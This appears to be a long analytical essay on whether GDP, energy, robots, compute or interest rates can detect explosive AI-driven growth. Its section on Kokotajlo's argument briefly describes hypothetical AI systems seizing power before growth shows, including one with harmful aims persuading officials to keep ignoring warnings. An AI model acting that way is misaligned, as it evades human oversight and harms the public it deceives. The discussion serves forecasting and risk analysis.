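Switching from gross to net product makes little difference in this example. If the AI sector's equipment lost only 5 percent of its value each year, net growth in year five would be 43.7 percent. If the equipment lost all its value in a year, half the sector's output would go to replacing it, and net growth would be 29.4 percent. In that case, net product would pass the threshold in year six, one year after gross product. Subtracting wear removes the machines that replace old ones but keeps the machines that only build more machines, so net product, the SNA's preferred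 measure, doesn't indicate whom the output is for.

The gap between gross and net product matters more once a boom levels off. Suppose an economy starts making $30 billion of chips a year, each of which lasts three years and loses a third of its value in each year after it is made. Gross product is $30 billion higher every year. The net gain is $30 billion in the first year, $20 billion in the second, $10 billion in the third and nothing from then on, because all the new chips replace old ones. If the chips lasted ten years, the net gain in the fourth year would still be $21 billion. (These figures leave out the services that the chips provide.)

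Data centres currently earn enough to cover the cost of replacing servers often. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a modern rack with 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million, including its share of the building. The server accounts for roughly two thirds of that. The rack rents for at least $6.6 million a year and costs about $0.2 million a year to run. Wear on the server uses up about 9 percent of the rent left after running costs if the server lasts five years, and 23 percent if it lasts two. These figures assume that the rack is always in use and that rents don't fall. Carpinelli and colleagues note that owners can extend the useful lives of older chips by moving them to less demanding work, but still expect frequent replacement to make the effect on net income much smaller than the effect on gross income in the long run.

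National accounts treat equipment as a fixed asset only if firms use it in production for more than a year. A chip that became obsolete after eleven months would count as an intermediate input, so most of its value would drop out of gross product as well. Carpinelli and colleagues warn that statisticians may already misclassify some AI servers this way. If an AI boom made firms replace hardware faster, reclassification alone could lower measured GDP growth.

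Human consumption is the strictest of the three tests, and in the example nothing the AI sector makes for itself counts toward it. However, this test can detect explosive growth very late. Suppose the AI sector keeps doubling through year six and then starts giving people half of what it makes. Human consumption would jump from about 105 to 267, a rise of more than 150 percent, after five years of ordinary growth.

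The switch is possible only if the AI sector can make things that people want. Trammell defines real GDP, leaving aside government and trade, as what real consumption would be if people saved nothing. By that definition, the sector's 160 units in year five count toward GDP if its factories could switch to making houses and medicines. If they can only make more factories, the people in the example could consume at most about 105 that year. Official statistics value both kinds of factory at their market price. For human owners, that price depends largely on what they expect the factory to bring them eventually, so it is hard to see why they would keep paying for machines that could never serve anyone.

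### The dispute over "ghost GDP"

In February 2026 the investment research firm Citrini Research gave output without human buyers a popular name, "ghost GDP". Its *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), written as a memo from June 2028, is explicitly a scenario, not a prediction. In it, AI replaces office workers, profits and productivity soar, wages collapse and unemployment reaches 10.2 percent. The memo notes that machines spend nothing on discretionary goods. Commentators in the scenario use "ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the national accounts but "never circulates through the real economy".

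The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that the real crisis was ignorance of macroeconomic fundamentals, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The phrase is misleading as accounting. All output in GDP is either bought or added to someone's inventory, and producing it generates an equal amount of income. Citrini Research gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million and $20 million. If its sales stay the same, its value added falls by $15 million because it buys more inputs, while the value added of the AI firms rises by $15 million, so GDP doesn't change. Workers lose $30 million, and the company and its AI suppliers each gain $15 million. If their owners neither spend nor invest this money, sales fall somewhere, and so does GDP.

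*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) gives ghost GDP a formal definition:

ghost GDP = growth rate of real output − growth rate of labour income

Ghost GDP measures how fast labour's share of income is falling. This is useful to know, but it differs from the amount of output that people don't consume. If output grows by 5 percent and labour income by 2 percent, ghost GDP is 3 percentage points, even if shareholders spend all their profits on consumption. The paper also notes that AI can raise people's purchasing power by lowering prices, especially where competition is strong.

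The reinvesting AI sector fits the name better, since its output counts in full and no person consumes any of it. But its output has a buyer, because the sector invests everything it makes, and it can grow this way without anyone losing their job. Nominal GDP in Citrini's economy rises at mid-to-high single-digit rates before the crash, which isn't explosive growth.

SemiAnalysis, another research firm, makes the opposite complaint. It uses "dark output" to mean AI work that national accounts can't currently measure. Both complaints can be true, since GDP can include a data centre that benefits few people and leave out a free answer that helps many.

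### Growth for whom?

One argument for counting the AI sector is that its size matters even if people get nothing from it. In year five of the example, it produces more than the whole human economy. It would need land, energy and raw materials, and whoever controlled it might be able to use its factories to make weapons. It would then be dangerous to rely on the 2 percent growth figure for human consumption. This argument supports measuring production, but not necessarily with GDP. Trammell suggests tracking energy use to see how fast an economy is using up resources.

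On another view, production that satisfies no human want isn't economic growth in the usual sense. *Comments from reviewer*, an unnamed reviewer's response to a report on AI and 30 percent growth, treats human consumption as the only reason to raise output, provided that people stay in charge and own everything. It sets a rough ceiling of $4 billion on what one person could consume in a year, about the amount by which Bill Gates's wealth rose from 2017 to 2018. Average output per person, about $23,000 in 2017, would reach that ceiling in about 46 years at 30 percent growth and in roughly 600 years at 2 percent.

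The ceiling is arbitrary, since a gain in wealth is not consumption, but the result doesn't depend much on it. A ceiling a hundred times lower would still take 28 years to reach. The reviewer suggests that people might then want more variety, so innovation and happiness could keep rising while GWP per person did not. If output kept growing by 30 percent, it would be hard to say which people the extra output was for.

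*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) also questions consumption as a measure, because AI systems could raise measured consumption by manipulating what people want. It proposes keeping GDP as a record of production but judging progress by whether people gain lasting and fairly shared capabilities.

A third possibility is to treat AI systems as economic agents, as Korinek does in the two-island example, where AIs buy oil from humans and sell them services. Output that only AIs use would then have a consumer, which would change what counts as final. Today, a worker's lunch is final consumption, even though the worker couldn't do the job without eating, but the electricity that keeps an AI system working is an intermediate input. Suppose AI systems produce 40 units of electricity and 60 of new machines, and use all the electricity to build the machines. Their GDP is 60 under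 current rules, but would be 100 if statisticians recorded the electricity as the AIs' own consumption.

In the reinvesting example, that change would raise the AI sector's starting size from 5 to 8.3. Total growth would reach 41 percent in year four, passing the threshold a year earlier. Classifying the AIs' electricity as consumption or as an input doesn't show whether they benefit from it.

Treating AIs as consumers would also complicate measures of growth per person. If each AI system counted as a person and the number of systems doubled every year, their total output could double every year with no growth per person. One 2026 bet on growth avoids this problem by counting only humans in the population.

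## Which physical and computing measures could show explosive growth?

Physical quantities such as electricity or steel could show explosive growth without the disputes over prices and final output that come with GDP. A useful measure must be countable without prices, cover the whole world, and move with whatever the claim is about. Some economists watch interest rates and capital's share of income for signs of an AI boom, but both depend on prices. AI computing power fails the third condition for claims about output, because it has grown by far more than 30 percent a year while world output has grown at its usual pace. Electricity probably comes closest to meeting all three conditions.

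*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues for measuring physical output rather than GDP, because prices would stop being a useful guide if machines made everything, including more machines. Military power, jobs and material abundance would still depend on how much people and machines built. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds that new kinds of product could make GDP ambiguous, while physical growth is easier to measure.

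| Measure | Latest level | Growth per year | Increase needed for 30 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary energy | 600 exajoules | 1.7 percent | 180 exajoules |
| Electricity | About 30,000 terawatt-hours | 3 percent | 9,000 terawatt-hours |
| Electricity for data centres | 485 terawatt-hours | 16 percent (projected to 2030) | 146 terawatt-hours |
| Crude steel | About 1.9 billion tonnes | About zero since 2019 | 570 million tonnes |
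| Industrial robots in use | 5 million | 9 percent | 1.5 million |
| AI computing power | Over 15 million H100 equivalents | About 200 percent | Already exceeded |
| AI labour | No agreed count | Unknown | Unknown |

### Energy and electricity

Primary energy is the energy in fuels, sunlight, wind and other sources before conversion into electricity or motion. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts growth in the world total at 1.7 percent in 2025. The International Energy Agency (IEA) puts it at 1.3 percent in *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026), compared with an average of 1.4 percent over the previous decade. The difference would hardly matter for a test set at 30 percent, about 18 times the higher estimate.

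Forecasters already use energy in this way. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite a forecasting question about when world energy consumption will first exceed 130 percent of its level in every earlier year, and a bet between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders includes an energy clause. MacAskill and Moorhouse also calculate that people could raise primary energy use a hundredfold by capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2 percent of the oceans or deserts. Growth of that size would take nearly 18 years at 30 percent a year.

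The main weakness of primary energy as a measure is that it includes waste. About two thirds of the world's energy supply is lost as heat, according to the Energy Institute, and an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of a petrol one. If solar panels and electric motors replaced fuels and engines, useful energy could nearly triple, which is roughly four years of explosive growth, with no increase in total primary energy.

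Electricity avoids most of this problem, and its use grew by about 3 percent in 2025. The Energy Institute reports that solar power grew by 30 percent and reached 8.7 percent of generation, and the IEA puts the increase in solar power at 600 terawatt-hours (TWh). Together these figures imply a world total of about 30,000 TWh. A test has to use a total because solar power alone grew at the explosive rate in an ordinary year. Electricity use can overstate growth when people switch from other fuels, for example by buying electric cars.

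Electricity generation could also be a late indicator of explosive growth. In Binder's model of an economy that starts building robots as fast as it can, generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, so it grows by an average of 19 percent a year during the first doubling and 41 percent during the second. A threshold of 30 percent annual growth might therefore not be reached until the world was generating nearly twice as much electricity as before.

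Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity. The IEA projects that their use could double by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). A rise from 485 TWh in 2025 to 1,000 TWh in 2030 would be growth of about 16 percent a year, but would add only about a third of a percentage point to annual growth in world electricity use. Even if their use grew 30 percent a year, data centres would use about 1,800 TWh in 2030, or 6 percent of today's world total.

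### When energy and output separate

The relationship between energy and output is

energy growth = (1 + g)(1 − e) − 1

where g is output growth and e is the fall in energy used per unit of output. Over the last 75 years, according to the Energy Institute, energy demand rose sixfold and the world economy 14-fold. Those figures imply growth of 2.4 and 3.6 percent a year, so energy per unit of output fell by about 1.1 percent a year. If output grew by 30 percent and e stayed at 1.1 percent, energy would grow by 28.6 percent, just missing the threshold. With e at 10 percent, energy would grow by 17 percent, and with e at 23 percent it would not grow at all.

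A fall of that size would be unprecedented for existing activities, but it could happen if the new output were different in kind. Suppose the world produces 100 units of output with 600 exajoules, or 6 per unit. Output then grows by 30 percent in a year, mostly in software, medicine and design, and each of the 30 extra units takes only 2 exajoules. Energy use rises 10 percent, to 660 exajoules, and energy per unit of output falls by 15 percent. If output kept growing by 30 percent a year and each added unit still took 2 exajoules, energy use would grow by about 18 percent in the fifth year and 25 percent in the tenth, approaching but never reaching 30 percent.

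An energy test therefore suits claims about factories and machines better than claims about all output. Energy growth of 30 percent would be strong evidence that something extraordinary was happening, since wasted energy could not plausibly grow that fast worldwide. Ordinary energy growth would be weaker evidence that output was growing normally.

### Steel and other bulk materials

World crude steel production has stayed between about 1.8 and 2 billion tonnes a year since 2019, while world output has grown by nearly a fifth in real terms. Cement production, at around 4 billion tonnes, has gradually declined. Both depend heavily on Chinese construction, which has slowed.

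During China's earlier boom, steel production instead overstated economic growth. It grew by more than 20 percent a year in the early 2000s, while the economy grew by about 10 percent, because China was building cities and factories unusually fast. Producers can also switch from one material to another, such as from steel to aluminium. Combining several materials would help, but sand and gravel would dominate a total measured by weight, and weighting materials by value would make the measure depend on prices again.

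Materials would be more informative about an economy run by robots. In Binder's calculation, such an economy growing at its maximum rate mostly produces machinery, materials, energy and factories. A 30 percent increase in world steel production in one year would equal more than half of China's annual output, so it would be easy to detect.

### Counting robots

The International Federation of Robotics (IFR) counts industrial robots, which it defines as reprogrammable, automatically controlled manipulators with at least three axes. In *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), it reports that factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 11 percent more than in 2024. China installed 354,000 of these, up 20 percent, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026), so installations in the rest of the world must have been roughly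 flat. The number of robots in use rose by about 400,000 in 2025, whereas 30 percent growth would require an increase of 1.5 million in a year.

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates production of a wider range of machines. The last column converts the paper's doubling times for 2022 to 2025 into annual growth.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time of production | Growth per year |
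|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months | 300 percent |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months | 130 percent |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 98 months | 9 percent |
| Wheeled | 33 million | 42 months | 22 percent |
| Drone | 16 million | 33 months | 29 percent |

Production of humanoid robots is growing ten times as fast as the explosive threshold, but Denain and Rivière explain that most buyers want them for research or marketing, because the robots can't yet do much useful work. A count of all robots would mainly track robot vacuum cleaners. Counts also don't measure quality, so a robot that works twice as fast as its predecessor still counts as one.

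Even if robot production grew explosively for years, most work could remain unchanged. Denain and Rivière find it plausible that production would reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand for capable robots surged at the end of 2027 and people still ran the factories. Ten million humanoids, each doing the work of three people, would replace less than 1 percent of the world's workers.

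Wartime production also shows that output of one product can grow much faster than the economy as a whole. American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year after the country mobilised for the Second World War, while real US GDP never grew by as much as 20 percent in a year.

### How quickly could robots reproduce?

A count of robots shows how fast their number is growing now, while people still have to help make them. The time robots and automated factories would need to copy themselves shows how fast they could multiply without that help. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) is named after a feedback loop in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. The paper is presented as a rough research note and describes three stages.

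In the first, AI directs human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better instructions could double what each manual worker produces, better management could triple what firms produce, and people who lose office jobs could double the number of manual workers. Multiplying these gives a factor of 12, which they round to ten. The forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* suggests this could happen within a few years. It would be a level effect, though easily fast enough to count as explosive. The estimate relies on the gaps between average and top workers and firms, and assumes AI could close most of them at once.

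In the second stage, robots replace human physical labour and the factories can reproduce. Davidson and Hadshar put the initial doubling time at about a year, using two methods:

- US manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all that value became new capital, the capital would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut this to a year or less.
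- A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people earning $40,000 each would pay for itself in five months. Having to build new factories quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one.

Both methods depend on how much output people reinvest. With the manufacturing figures, reinvesting all output gives growth of about 48 percent a year before subtracting wear, while reinvesting half gives 24 percent. The first method also leaves out the mines, power stations and transport that factories rely on. Davidson and Hadshar describe the initial doubling time in one place as a few years. That difference would matter for the definition, because an economy that doubles every three years grows by only 26 percent a year.

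Binder's estimate accounts for the missing suppliers. It combines the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, with data on the equipment each industry holds. Binder calculates the fastest rate at which all the industries could expand together if machines did all the work. At that rate, output would double about once a year, or every 20 months if half of it went to uses other than expansion. With construction delays included, the doubling time is still well under two years, and giving up fossil fuels brings it closer to two.

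MacAskill and Moorhouse get similar growth rates from a simpler calculation. In their example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three quarters of them work on making more factories. The number of factories then rises by 75 percent every two years, or 32 percent a year. If only two thirds worked on new factories, growth would be 29 percent a year, so a small change in the share reinvested can determine whether growth counts as explosive.

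These estimates all assume that machines can do nearly every physical task, and none shows when that will be true, so they are not independent evidence that an industrial explosion will happen. They are more useful for showing that explosive growth would not require exotic technology once machines can do those tasks.

Growth could then accelerate. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times for each doubling of its growth rate. In the growth equation dY/dt = kY^r, where Y is the number of robots, this corresponds to r between 1.2 and 2. If it takes three doublings, r is about 1.33, and a robot population that starts with a one-year doubling time would become infinite in the model after 4.3 years.

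Davidson and Hadshar call the third stage nanotechnology, in which tiny machines build larger structures. They suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Animals show that physics allows complex things to reproduce this fast, but they don't have to make computer chips or steel.

Nobody can observe a robot reproduction time yet, since people still do much of the work of making robots. The closest available figure is the growth rate of the robot population. At 9 percent a year, the population doubles in eight years. To test for an industrial explosion, observers would need to track both that rate and the human labour that goes into each new robot.

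### Why computing power grows explosively while GDP does not

Epoch AI adds up the AI chips that companies have sold or delivered and expresses the total in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 processors that would provide the same computing power. In January 2026 the total exceeded 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the total roughly tripled in 2025.

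The quantity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. In 2023 it grew roughly sixfold. Both figures are estimates from company reports and similar sources, and some of the chips sold may not yet have a data centre or power supply.

Measuring computing capacity without prices still requires deciding which qualities of a chip to count, and that choice affects measured growth. Epoch AI found that over one year, standard computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, but capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold because it also depends on memory and on how quickly chips communicate.

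By any of these measures, AI computing power is growing several times faster than the explosive threshold. World GDP is not growing that fast, partly because AI chips are still a tiny part of the economy. Epoch AI estimates that the chips in its January total need over 10 gigawatts of power. Running at 10 gigawatts all year would use about 88 TWh, or 0.3 percent of the world's electricity. A sector this small can triple without much visible effect on the total.

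Falling prices also limit how much the extra computing adds to GDP, and computing power is only an input. Extra chips can help design a house or diagnose an illness, but someone still has to build the house and treat the patient.

The number of transistors on a leading chip doubled about every two years for decades, a growth rate of about 41 percent a year. Anyone who used computing power as a proxy for GDP from the 1970s on would have wrongly concluded that the economy was growing explosively.

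A slowdown in chip sales would also be only limited evidence against an approaching explosion, because AI could keep improving for some time on the same hardware. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. Computing power is a good measure of how fast companies are expanding the capacity to run AI, but connecting it to output would require knowing how much work that capacity does.

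### AI labour in human-worker equivalents

That work can be expressed as the number of people it would take to do it. No statistical agency publishes such a figure, and estimates from hardware depend almost entirely on the conversion rate. Fifteen million H100s could replace 1.5 million people if it takes ten to do one person's work, or 150 million if each can do the work of ten people. Erdil and Besiroglu's 2023 ceiling of 100 million simulated workers for all the world's computers falls between these figures.

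A different kind of estimate starts from actual use. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, AI was in use on about 1.4 percent of the work people do. If the same share applied to the roughly 160 million workers in the United States, AI would be in use on work equivalent to that of about 2.2 million people, though people still do part of those tasks themselves.

Measuring AI output by the hours a person would have needed also exaggerates growth, because many of AI's uses have no sensible human equivalent. If a chatbot writes a billion messages that nobody would have paid a person to write, this measure values them at the old, high cost of writing. GDP at old prices would exaggerate growth for the same reason.

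MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that total AI cognitive labour is growing more than 500 times as fast as total human cognitive labour. If human research effort grows by 4 percent a year, a rate 500 times as high is 2,000 percent, or a 21-fold increase each year. Such growth would have little effect on the combined total while AI's share was small, but it would dominate the total soon after the two became comparable.

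Suppose AI labour grows only as fast as chip sales, 2.5-fold a year, and human labour grows by 1 percent a year. Total labour grows by 30 percent a year once AI does about a fifth of all work. Reaching that share would take three and a half years if AI now does as much work as 1 percent of the human workforce, and about six years if it does as much as 0.1 percent. The share of work that AI does is therefore more informative than the growth rate of AI labour. Even with total labour growing by 30 percent a year, output would grow by only about 20 percent, assuming a labour exponent of 0.7 and no growth in capital or productivity.

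## Would GDP growth give early warning of transformative AI?

GDP growth could confirm that AI had transformed the economy, but it might give little warning. Output rises only after people have adopted AI systems and reorganised production around them, and some of AI's most important effects could come before then. Economists have therefore looked for earlier signs, including capital's share of income and long-term interest rates.

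### Why forecasters chose world output

Gross world product (GWP) covers every industry, statisticians already publish it, and rough estimates go back thousands of years. Cotra could define transformative AI by a tenfold rise in the growth rate without predicting which inventions would cause it, and Christiano could define a slow takeoff by the order in which output doubles. The long record also seemed useful for forecasting dates. Roodman's model of that record gives a median date of 2047 for GWP reaching infinity, which Kokotajlo calculates would put transformative AI in about 2037.

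Some people also draw conclusions from recent growth, arguing that if AI were less than five years from transforming the economy, it would already be raising output noticeably. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo disputed this reasoning in a 2020 essay.

### Kokotajlo's case against GWP

Kokotajlo argues that people who want to reduce the risks from AI need forecasts of how long they have to act. The important date for them is the "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to influence what happens. This could be the day an AI system seizes power, or it could come earlier, when a company deploys the system or finishes training it.

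Advances in AI would cause both the point of no return and faster growth, each after some delay. The two might require different AI abilities, and the delays might differ by years. He gives several reasons why faster growth could come after the point of no return.

AI could become transformative before GDP growth accelerates, partly because new abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run could be worth it to a political faction, but it couldn't profitably replace ordinary workers. Taking power can also be faster than accelerating the world economy, which requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI system with harmful aims might only have to persuade officials to keep ignoring the few researchers who warn about it.

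GDP could also miss the decisive technology, because rival powers might keep their best AI secret instead of selling it. Even if a government bought a system for $100 million that could decide a war, the purchase would be less than a ten-thousandth of a percent of world output. Destruction may also be easier than growth. Kokotajlo thinks dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth.

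His historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, yet GWP was still roughly on its ancient trend. Growth didn't pick up much until around 1850. Many other societies had passed the point of no return long before anything unusual appeared in the economic data. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy.

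GWP has similar problems as a measure of takeoff speed. Kokotajlo wants to know whether small failures will come before large ones, whether AI systems will be diverse, whether people will be alert to the risk, whether many groups will share the lead, and how strange the world will have become. Suppose a government builds a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It soon outmanoeuvres its opponents but is too expensive to change the economy much for years. GWP then doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so the takeoff counts as slow under Christiano's rule, even though people had little time to respond.

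Kokotajlo accepts that GDP growth could accelerate years before the point of no return, and claims only that the two are loosely connected.

### Replies to Kokotajlo

In the comments, one reader objected that European growth was already unusual by 1700. Britain's population, a rough guide to output before industrialisation, grew by about 0.13 percent a year from 1000 to 1500 and 0.4 percent from 1500 to 1700, when world population grew by 0.18 percent. The reader suggested looking at leading countries instead of the world. Kokotajlo agreed that their GDP was a better gauge, because growth would probably accelerate there first, but thought most of his argument still applied.

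The two then compared the Industrial Revolution with a faster modern equivalent, in which US output would double in 15 years and then again in seven, growing about 5 percent a year and then 10 percent. An observer might not be confident that a new era had begun until the second doubling ended, and by then life would already have become strange. National figures are also prone to the false alarms described earlier, such as those from Guyana's oil boom and Ireland's accounting jump.

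Another objection is that AI can be useful in many more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some extra growth should come before a catastrophe. Kokotajlo replies that faster growth might require automating about 30 percent of the tasks people do, and by then AI might well be able to cause at least one kind of catastrophe. The 30 percent is a guess, and his reply shows only that it is uncertain which would come first. He concedes that the market value of leading AI projects would be a significantly better proxy than GWP.

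A later forum post, *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”*, adds that governments might keep AI out of industries such as housing and medicine. Very capable AI could then exist and help with AI safety research without making everyone rich. A commenter asks which metrics would have shown computers replacing typists. Employment by occupation would have, but GDP would not.

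### A definition and a warning signal do different jobs

Growth of 30 percent a year is a reasonable definition of economic impact, but as a warning it would come too late for many purposes. A definition only has to let people determine afterward whether the impact happened, while a warning signal has to change early enough for them to act and should rarely change for other reasons.

Smaller rises in growth might come early enough to serve as a warning, depending on the path growth takes. On the hyperbola with r = 2, growth passes 6 percent about 13 years before it passes 30 percent. On the path Kokotajlo describes, growth goes from 3 to 300 percent with no such interval. Growth can also reach 6 percent for reasons unrelated to AI, as world growth roughly did in 2021 because economies were recovering from the pandemic.

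Growth in computing power might be a useful early sign that AI is advancing, but it would be a poor definition of economic impact, because computing power has grown explosively for years while gross world product has grown normally.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus looked for warning signs that would appear before growth itself became extreme. In his model, output comes from labour and "information capital", such as computers and software, which improves at a rapid rate h. If α is capital's share of income, then

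growth of output = α × (h + growth of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily firms can replace labour with capital. If it is above 1, capital's share of income, α, rises towards 1 as capital improves. Growth then accelerates, because extra output can be turned into capital that produces still more output. With an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving by 10 percent a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rise rapidly, even as labour's share of income falls towards zero.

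The model implies six signs of an approaching singularity, which Nordhaus checked against US data in 2015.

| Series | What should happen | What the data showed |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth | Accelerate | Averaged 1.3 percent a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline |
| Capital's share of income | Rise towards 100 percent | Rose by almost 0.5 points a year after 2000 |
| Price of capital relative to wages | Fall ever faster | Fell by 1.5 percent a year in the 1990s, but only 0.5 percent from 2000 to 2012 |
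| Capital relative to output | Rise ever faster | Fell by 0.2 percent a year from 2000 to 2012 |
| Information capital's share of all capital | Rise towards 100 percent | Intellectual property rose from 2.8 percent in 1960 to 6.4 percent in 2012, while information-processing equipment fell from 4.5 percent in 1990 to 3.7 percent |
| Real wage growth | Accelerate | Slowed from 2.0 percent a year in the 1990s to 1.1 percent from 2000 to 2013 |

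Only capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital were moving in a direction consistent with an approaching singularity. Nordhaus sets the threshold for a singularity at growth of 20 percent a year, which the simulation passes when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. If the recent trend continued, capital would reach that share in 2100, plus or minus 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80 percent of the capital stock.

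A January 2017 revision dropped the tests based on capital prices and wages and added two others. The first puts the elasticity of substitution close to 1, but the data can't reliably show whether it is above or below 1. The second checks whether poor statistics are hiding a surge in productivity. If the statistics missed improvements in the computing that firms use, measured productivity should jump in the industries that use it, but Nordhaus found no broad jump by 2014. He still concluded that the singularity "is not near".

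More recent figures don't clearly change this conclusion. US total factor productivity grew by 0.8 percent in 2025, below its post-war average. Labour's share of income in the US non-farm business sector had fallen to about 54 percent by late 2025, leaving about 46 percent for capital. At Nordhaus's rate of increase, capital's share would still not reach 80 percent until nearly 2100. Information capital is the series most likely to have changed since Nordhaus's analysis, because the United States now spends about 2.5 percent of GDP a year on data centres and their equipment.

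### Can past data reveal a threshold?

A forum comment on Nordhaus objects that if AI starts to improve itself rapidly only after reaching some level of ability, economic statistics from before that point would show almost no sign of what comes next. Productivity growth of 1 percent would then be equally consistent with a singularity in five years and with no singularity at all.

This is a strong objection to treating the tests as evidence against a sudden change. The tests are more informative about the gradual singularity in Nordhaus's model, where capital's share should rise for decades before growth becomes extreme. Nordhaus expected such signs to give people time to consider how to organise society, but Kokotajlo doubts that they would.

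Even for a gradual change, the dates depend on extending trends in a straight line, although the hypothesis is about acceleration. If capital's share starts at 40 percent and rises by 0.47 percentage points every year, it takes 85 years to reach 80 percent. If the annual increase starts at 0.47 points but grows by 5 percent a year, it takes 34 years.

Participants in the forum discussion *[Link post] Are we approaching the singularity?* disagreed about how much weight the tests deserve. One argued that both acceleration and stagnation tend to persist, so the slow growth of recent decades should delay Roodman's projected date by at least 20 to 40 years. Based on economic arguments alone, this participant thought the chance of a singularity by 2100 was probably below 50 percent, but did not rule out one soon. Another pointed out that Nordhaus's model is not inherently more trustworthy than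 Roodman's, because it relies on more assumptions about how technology affects production.

### Interest rates as a forecast

Unlike output, interest rates depend on what people expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that expectations of explosive growth should raise long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. In the simplest model,

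r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. The growth rate of consumption is g, and σ measures how willing people are to shift consumption between years in response to interest rates. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, consumption growth of 1 percent gives an interest rate of 2 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

If people expected extinction, they would see little point in saving, which would also raise interest rates. High rates could therefore be a warning of transformative AI, but they wouldn't show whether investors expected abundance or disaster.

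There are good reasons to doubt Kokotajlo's suggestion that AI companies' market value would be a better guide, because share prices are harder to interpret. If AI kills everyone, shares are worth nothing. If it doesn't, governments might still take over the leading companies, or the profits might go to firms that aren't publicly traded. Faster growth also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount future profits, which could push share prices down.

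Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and real interest rates by comparing economists' ten-year growth forecasts with real rates across many countries. When expected growth rose by 1 percentage point, real rates typically rose by about half a point. The direction was consistent, but expected growth explained only a small part of the variation in rates. The forecasts also moved by small amounts, so applying the result to 30 percent growth extrapolates far beyond the data.

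### What current rates imply

In *Basil Halperin*, an interview with Benzell and Fradkin published by May 2026, Halperin put the US real interest rate at 1.8 percent for ten years and 2.6 percent for thirty. Rates had risen by 2 or 3 points since their pandemic low, when they were negative. But the ten-year rate was in line with the previous 25 years, and the thirty-year rate was only slightly high. Halperin doubted that AI explained much of the rise.

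The original forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish offered two explanations for low rates. Either transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years, or markets are badly underestimating it. But there is a third possibility, because rates respond only weakly to a small chance of explosive growth. Suppose consumption will grow by 1 percent a year for five years, and then by either 1 percent or 30 percent for another five. With the same values for ρ and σ, the ten-year rate depends on the chance investors give to the boom:

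| Chance of the boom | Ten-year real rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2.0 percent |
| 10 percent | 2.8 percent |
| 50 percent | 6.8 percent |
| Certain | 16.5 percent |

An extra dollar matters most to investors if the boom doesn't happen, so a bond's price depends mainly on that case. Rates near 2 percent are therefore good evidence that investors as a group don't consider explosive growth likely in the next ten years, but weak evidence that they give it less than a 10 percent chance. Halperin's own forecast, a 10 to 15 percent chance of things getting "really crazy" before 2030, would have only a modest effect on rates in this model.

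Halperin thinks of the interest rate as reflecting a wealth-weighted average of beliefs. With such an average, the people who know most about AI would have little influence unless they controlled a large share of investors' money. Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded in March, discusses why Silicon Valley's expectations haven't yet shown up in rates. Andrey Fradkin suspects that by the time enough investors expected 30 percent growth, other statistics would already show it. Halperin disagrees, because interest rates can rise before anyone builds the necessary data centres and power stations.

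### Could AI lower interest rates?

Explosive growth might not raise interest rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the general objection that economic growth is not one thing. Chow and colleagues acknowledge a specific version of this, based on Trammell's work. If new goods keep appearing, an extra dollar may stay just as valuable to people however much they consume, so they would have no reason to save less. The same is true if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. Uncertainty can also lower rates, because people save more when they fear they will lose out.

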